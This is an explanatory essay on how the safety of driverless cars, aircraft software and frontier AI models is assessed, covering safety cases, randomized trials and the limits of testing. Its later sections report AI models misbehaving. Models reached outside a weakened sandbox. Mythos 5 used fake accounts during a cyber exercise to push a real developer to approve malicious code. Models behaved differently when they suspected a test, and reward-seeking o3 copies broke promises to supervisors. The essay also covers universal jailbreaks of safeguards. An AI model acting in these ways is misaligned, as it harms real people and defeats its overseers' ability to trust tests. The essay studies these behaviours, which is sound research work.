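By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest calculation, but that calculation applies only if there have been no deaths. Zipper reported that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in roughly their first 127 million miles, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got fewer miles per death than the American drivers' average of about 80 million.

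Two crashes in 127 million miles are too few to support that comparison. The 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo's cars could therefore have been anywhere from more than four times as deadly as the average driver to less than a sixth as deadly. Raifman, Koopman and Waymo all agree that there aren't enough miles for a clear conclusion. Koopman has estimated that reaching one will take about two billion miles.

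The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, because the same crashes tend to cause both. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries could be different for robotaxis. Liu suggests, for instance, that their passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a severe crash more deadly.

### How aviation gets past the limit

Aircraft makers can't test for a billion hours, so they rely on redundancy and on strict control of how engineers write software.

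Redundancy lets engineers use measurable failure rates to calculate one too low to measure directly. Suppose a flight computer fails at random once in 100,000 hours, which the maker can show with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. If an aircraft has two of these computers, and either can do the job alone, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Two computers running the same software will make the same mistake at the same moment. Even if separate teams write separate versions to avoid this, the versions can fail together because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they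 would have by chance. Butler and Finelli concluded that a maker couldn't assume independence, and that proving it would take as much testing as the original problem.

For software, aviation therefore relies mainly on a standard called DO-178C. The FAA accepts it as a way of complying with its rules. The standard sorts software into five levels according to how bad a failure would be. Level A covers software that could cause a catastrophe, and its developers must meet 71 objectives. Among other things, they must:

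- write down what the software should do, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it;
- explain or remove any code that no requirement accounts for;
- have someone other than the author check much of the work;
- test every condition that affects a decision, and show that each one can change the outcome by itself.

As an example of the last of these, suppose the software may reverse an engine's thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the engine is idling. The developers must test it with both conditions true, with only the first false and with only the second false. If the software still reversed the thrust in the second test, they would know that it wasn't checking whether the wheels were on the ground.

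Meeting Level A doesn't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C explicitly avoids giving software a failure rate. The argument for the standard is that software written this way has caused very few accidents. The method also can't detect a bad specification, such as the one for MCAS, which did what Boeing had designed it to do.

### Why this fits learned systems badly

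The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says the agency's usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, which is hard when the system learned its task from data. It concludes that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI.

DO-178C is hard to apply to a neural network. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks whether an aircraft's wheels are on the ground, but not to the weights that make a network recognise a pedestrian. Nor can anyone write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use learning. Testing every part of the code shows little, since a single image may run through almost every calculation in the network. Redundancy also helps less, because two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

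The FAA plans to start with less dangerous uses and develop its methods from experience. It wants separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service until its designer changes it, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting while in use. Tests of a learned system are at least done on the system that people will use, but a learning system could come to behave differently than it did in testing without anyone deciding to change it.

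Aviation already uses some machine learning. The FAA gives the example of a newer collision-avoidance system, which uses risk models developed with machine learning instead of rules that engineers wrote for particular scenarios. Unlike a general-purpose language model, that system has a narrow task, with a few measurable inputs and a short list of possible instructions to the pilot.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

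Medicine can use clinical trials to test systems that nobody fully understands. Two recent trials randomly assigned people to groups with or without AI, and both show how a trial's size limits what it can detect.

The first involved about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In half the cases, an AI program first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

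Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and had no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI also reduced their reading by 44%. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and some of which the screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a reduction of 12%.

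The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse, which they defined in advance as an increase of less than 20%, and the result just met that test. This is good evidence that hospitals can use the program to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers.

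The trial was too small and too short to show whether fewer women died. It also couldn't have found a rare failure. If the program always missed a type of tumour that affects one woman in 50,000, the AI group would have included about one such woman, and nobody would have noticed a pattern. The final results came out nearly five years after the first women joined in 2021. Waiting that long makes sense only if hospitals will still be using much the same program by then.

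### A randomised trial of AI and laboratory work

The second trial tested whether AI helps beginners with biology, which matters because companies worry about models helping people make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In a real laboratory, both groups then attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

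Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.75 to 2.6 times.

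Four of the 77 people in the trial completed the core tasks, so it is unlikely that more than about 12% of similar beginners would have done so with those models. A written test of biological knowledge couldn't have shown this, because people can know what to do and still fail to do it in the lab.

But with so few successes in either group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI had raised the completion rate from under 7% to more than 20%. That increase is tens of thousands of times larger than the two in a million allowed for each would-be attacker in the earlier example of a biological risk limit. The trial also involved beginners, so it can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist. And it ran in the summer of 2025, with models that companies had replaced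 by the time the results came out in February 2026.

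## Safety cases for vehicles and for AI models

No practical test can show by itself that a catastrophe will happen less than once in a billion hours. Engineers in several industries therefore combine many pieces of evidence in a safety case, which California and the new UN rules require for driverless cars. A safety case must also include an explanation of why the evidence, taken together, shows that the product is safe enough. The product counts as unsafe until that explanation convinces whoever has to decide.

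### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case needs four parts: a top claim about how safe the system is, a description of the setting in which the claim holds, arguments that break the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), says that a case should also clearly identify its own potential weaknesses, for instance in the summary.

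Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to run along a private road between its entrance and a car park. The maker claims that the shuttle will hit people no more often than a minibus with a careful driver would. The claim applies only to that road, in daylight, at up to 15 miles an hour, and without ice or fog. The maker splits it into four smaller claims, all of which must hold. (The details and figures are invented.)

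| Smaller claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for anyone who steps into its path | 3,000 staged crossings with dummies, without a miss | All the dummies were standing adults |
| It stops safely if fog or ice appears | Track tests with artificial fog and a wet, frozen surface | Nobody has tested patchy ice |
| It can still brake if a part fails | Engineers disabled each part in turn; there are two sets of brakes | Both sets of brakes use one battery |
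| Staff keep it in the condition in which the maker tested it | Maintenance schedule and training records | The hospital has only one trained technician |

By the rule of three, the 3,000 crossings without a miss in the first row suggest that the shuttle misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If people step in front of vehicles on this road about 20 times a year, the shuttle should hit at most one person every 50 years. The maker compares this with insurance records, which suggest that a human driver would hit someone about once every 30 years.

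A good reviewer would start with the last column. Many people outside a hospital use wheelchairs, so the tests left out some of those most at risk. The maker could repeat the tests with wheelchairs, or keep an attendant on board until it has. The shared battery is a more serious problem. The argument for having two sets of brakes assumes that they fail separately, but a dead battery would disable both at once.

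### From reactors to driverless cars

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. An operator today needs an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect nuclear safety. The regulator expects a satisfactory one before each major stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning.

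In other industries, companies mostly followed detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't make companies think hard enough about how their own systems might fail. The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms in 1992 and for railways in 1994.

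The main safety-case standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Phil Koopman, the engineer who wants Waymo to restart its mileage count after major updates, led its development. The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and its third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

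UL 4600 requires a safety case but doesn't specify how well a vehicle must drive. It gives the people writing the case long lists of things to consider, and they must add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its operational design domain. The standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient." A company can therefore work through all the lists and still produce an unconvincing case, so someone competent has to read it.

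### A safety case for an AI model

Most of the work on safety cases for frontier models began with two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model. Its top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an automated monitor reports suspected misuse to staff.

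The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. The developer lists "red lines", meaning abilities the model must not have, and tests the model for each one. The evidence includes the test results, a report from outside red-teamers, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much people could improve the model after release. The case allows for a year of better prompts and tools and some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

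Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound. The case is weakest in the step from the tests to the top claim. The shuttle's maker could get from 3,000 crossings to one collision in 50 years by arithmetic, but no similar calculation leads from a model's failure on a set of tests to one chance in ten million, so that step relies on expert judgement.

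### Three lines of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what makes the model safe, and each kind needs different evidence.

**The model cannot do the harm.** A red team works out how someone might cause a catastrophe with the model if it had no safeguards. The team then designs simpler tasks that the model would need to manage before it could help with any of those plans. Developers train the model on these tasks, because a model can fail a test just because it was prompted poorly. If it still fails after training, it probably lacks the ability. This is the only one of the three arguments that can easily still hold after a developer publishes the model's weights, since it doesn't depend on safeguards that someone could remove. But the red team must have thought of roughly the same plans as real attackers, and the argument no longer works once models become capable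 enough. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research are already uninformative because its models do too well on them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report.

**The safeguards stop it.** Here the developer accepts that the model could be dangerous and assumes that some users, or the model itself, will try as hard as they can to cause harm. A red team attacks the safeguards to test them. The developer also needs evidence that the safeguards are always running, which a red-team exercise may not provide. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

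**The model would not try.** To make this argument, the developer has to show that the model behaves well in a very wide range of situations and will continue to after release. Evidence from testing is weak at present because testers may miss rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour, millions of users will find situations the testers didn't, and a model might behave well only when it detects signs of testing. Clymer and colleagues expect a strong version of the argument to require fundamental research advances.

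They add a fourth possibility for much more powerful systems, in which people rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. Developers would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, so this approach depends on solving the previous problem.

A safety case can combine these arguments, and it must also cover systems working together. Two copies of a model might each be harmless under supervision, but one could approve the other's dangerous work. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three.

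### What AI companies have published

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a full safety case for a model it has released. Researchers, including some at the British government's AI Security Institute, have published sketches and templates for safety cases. The closest document from a company is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

Its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend) contains eight numbered claims, which together use all three lines of argument. Anthropic claims that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. It also claims that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that the risk of someone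 deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside analysis, finds the arguments for the last two claims unsatisfying.

In one of the claims, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and direct tests of them. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case, as two ordinary flight computers can make a very reliable pair, but only if they don't share a fault. If models tend to behave well because they are being tested, both the direct tests and the experience with earlier models could be less reliable as evidence. Anthropic lists this among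 the report's limitations.

The report still falls short of a full safety case. It covers several models together, including one that Anthropic had not released, and only a few kinds of catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a model can be in use long before a report covers it.

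### What the AI versions leave out

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases but use little of the method. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and that final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and explain why the developer can release it.

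The developer would start much earlier, by listing hazards. It would try to remove each hazard, reduce those it couldn't remove, and record what risk was left and who had accepted it. To deal with a model's knowledge of weapons, for instance, it might first look at the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add further safeguards. It would also record side effects, such as the tendency of some refusal training to make models flatter their users.

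They also object to covering only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of catastrophes. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is hazardous before it has done that much harm, and smaller failures may be the best warning of larger ones. Some published examples also have gaps in their logic. One template includes evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

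Most of this is fair to the 2024 papers, which concentrate on the decision to release a model. It applies less to Anthropic's August report, which examines how the company trained its models. But reviewing a training method afterwards is different from choosing one beforehand to make it easier to show that the model is safe.

### The Nimrod

A safety case can also make a product more dangerous by reassuring people who ought to be worried. The best evidence for this comes from the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees.

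BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

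The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The air force had already decided to fly the aircraft without waiting for the safety case. The people writing the safety case were explaining that decision, and they had little reason to look for a hazard that would change it.

An AI company that writes a safety case after announcing a launch date would be in much the same position. The nuclear regulator lists similar faults among the common problems its inspectors find. For example, operators add the justification after making the decision, or make an untested assumption early in the document and later treat it as fact. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk because safety cases encourage bad reasoning.

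The Nimrod disaster alone can't show that safety cases generally fail. Wilkinson, in a review published by the US Chemical Safety Board, argues that critics give it too much weight and that data from North Sea oil platforms don't support their criticisms. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms but take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military keep them, but shorten them and give front-line crews a major role in writing them.

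### Making a case harder to fake

Independent review is not always enough to prevent a weak safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. An earlier inquiry, into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. A useful reviewer needs to see the underlying evidence and be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

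METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this for part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That was a judgement about the argument and didn't mean that the risk was high. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR staff office space and access to internal tools, and agreed not to veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories it defines, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

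Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that, even with good access.

A duty to record evidence against the product would address confirmation bias more directly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, as in a trial with two sides. Feakins and colleagues object that "risk cases" were meant to replace safety cases and that the British military rejected them. Haddon-Cave did use the term for a replacement, but he meant a shorter document about managing risk. Having someone argue against a release is a different idea, and a sensible one when almost everyone else involved wants the release.

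Finally, the developer has to keep revising the case. If the hospital moves a bus stop, more people may step in front of the shuttle, which would make the figure of 20 times a year too low. AI models and their users change much faster. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. In August, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

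New evidence can emerge soon after a review. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

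## What tests of AI models can and cannot show

Most of the evidence in a safety case for an AI model comes from tests. Testers use them to answer three questions:

- What can the model do?
- Do its safeguards hold when people attack them?
- How does the model tend to behave when nobody is supervising it?

Companies often report on all three together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new kinds. It also reports that the company found no critical way around the model's safeguards and considers the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment low.

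The evidence behind these findings varies a lot in quality. Researchers have years of practice measuring what models can do. They can measure safeguards roughly, by how much effort it takes to break them. But nobody has a reliable way to measure how a model will behave unsupervised, and this gap matters more as companies let models work alone for hours.

### Abilities

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves a new problem, it can evidently solve problems of that kind. Testers learn less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or the right tools.

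Tools can greatly increase what a model can do. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the trade association techUK's summary of British government testing, notes that AI agents that can search or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. A company that tests its model without such tools could underestimate what customers will do with it.

A test shows the least a model can do, but a company deciding whether to release the model wants to know that a dangerous ability is absent. Developers can get a better estimate of the model's full ability by training it on the dangerous task before they test it, but someone may still draw out more with a method they didn't try.

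Even a clear measurement may not settle a decision about risk. Specialists worked on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2 in a test by Anthropic. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. He also doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

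### Getting it right every time

An average score also hides how often a model fails at things it can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had answered the original correctly. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a group.

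| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on one try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be correct. Some drop was inevitable, and if their mistakes had fallen at random, the average would have been about 60%. They did better than that because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

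A tester can easily miss the questions that models get wrong. In one group of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. Someone who had tested only one of those three would have seen little sign of a problem.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models did on one try, and the researchers have no figure for how consistently a person would answer 16 times. People had the most trouble with logic and arithmetic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A user who has just watched a model solve a difficult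 equation may therefore not think to check whether it can count the mugs in a picture.

Results also depend on how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning setting but only 35% at a low one. If a company tests its model at the highest setting and sells a cheaper service that uses a lower one, the published score will overstate how well that service performs.

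Rabanser and colleagues argue that it also matters whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail. A wrong answer given with a warning does less harm than one given confidently. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so it isn't clear that these warnings would help users.

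### Safeguards

Testers can measure a safeguard by how long it takes skilled people to get past it. Laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist power tools. Britain's AI Security Institute looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement.

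This measurement is useful because it lets people compare models and see progress. But the institute found a way to jailbreak every system it tested, and other people can copy a jailbreak once someone has found it.

Test results depend on which safeguards are running. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. These results are better evidence about the model itself than about the product people buy.

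Testers also need to count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test of resistance to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's filters will stop some harmless uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

### Behaviour without supervision

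An AI agent that can read a company's files may be able to leak or delete them. In a behaviour test, testers try to find out whether it would. They give the agent a task in a simulated workplace and see whether it does anything it shouldn't.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that was deliberately weakened so that the model could reach files and login details outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used this outside access in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

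That may be a dramatic improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also often shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it may be under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 3% of test scenarios, and both suspect a test 96% of the time. In ordinary use, they suspect one only 10% of the time. (Apart from the 96%, these figures are invented.)

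| | Misbehaves when it suspects a test | Misbehaves when it doesn't | Result in testing | Result in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Model B | 1% | 50% | 3% | 45% |

The two models get the same test result, but model B would be fifteen times as dangerous in use. In principle, testers could tell them apart by looking only at the scenarios in which the model doesn't suspect a test. This would be hard in practice, because there would be only about 40 such scenarios in a thousand, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

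The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 resembles model B, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to check this with tools that read the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the system card has almost no information on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

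According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because their training improved or because they are more aware of being tested. The article came out before Mythos 5.2, but the same question applies to that model's 3.1% figure.

#### When the model thinks nothing is real

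Evaluation awareness can also coincide with worse behaviour. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These included using fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

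Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

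They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that misbehaves whenever it concludes that it is in a simulation will be dangerous if it is mistaken, as Mythos 5 was.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests, are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. Repeating the test would have given regulators the same clean result each time. Similarly, if an AI model behaves better when its inputs look like a test, running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate of its behavior in ordinary use more precise but no more accurate.

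Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. The cars also always ran cleaner during the test, while a model that picks up signs of a test might behave better or worse than usual.

Watching what an AI model does in real work is the equivalent of the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen, and it is how Anthropic noticed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview. But a diesel car pollutes on every trip, so a few drives were enough to show that emissions on the road differed from those in laboratory tests. A model may do ordinary office work for months before it has an opportunity to do serious harm, and its behaviour during those months would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

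### Why a model might behave well only for its grader

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it helps explain why a system that behaves well in a test might not behave well in ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour.

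Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its reinforcement learning, and trained one on invented documents implying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

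The copy that had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy, even though the other copy's documents implied that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. For a version of o3 from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader's rewards, during training meant only to make it more capable.

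The researchers used documents rather than a prompt to tell the model what the grader preferred, partly because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to being tested instead. Their method may therefore help researchers study other tendencies that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure.

The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released product behaved. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training may not fix the problem. A model that is good at working out what graders want would do well in that training and score well on alignment tests afterwards, just as a well-aligned model would.

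#### How traits spread during training

Other researchers are trying to predict which traits training will produce. Such predictions would make release decisions less dependent on tests of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Under this framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

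The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation of this kind, borrowed from population genetics. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and that these attempts score *g* standard deviations higher than the alternatives. If *L* is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), then it changes during training at the rate

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π),

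where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour spreads faster if it earns a bigger advantage. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because training has few chances to reward it.

If *g* stays the same, the behaviour takes about three and a half times as long to grow from 1% to 10% of attempts as from 10% to 90%. A behaviour that testers see in one attempt in ten could therefore become dominant after relatively little further training. Beam's developers found they could predict changes more accurately by combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage in reward, which required them to be able to measure both.

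### Alignment failures that researchers can measure

Researchers make rapid progress on an alignment failure once they can measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents were set to work on ten such failures, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

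For each of ten failures, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvements didn't carry over.

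Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

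In another experiment, agents trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model. Developers of open models have reported using far more data for this stage. The scores covered only the same ten failures, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was equally well aligned in other ways.

### Failures that nobody can measure yet

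Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems where an agent has no score to check whether its latest idea worked, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. A person would have to judge the results on those problems, and could miss the agent's mistakes by judging badly.

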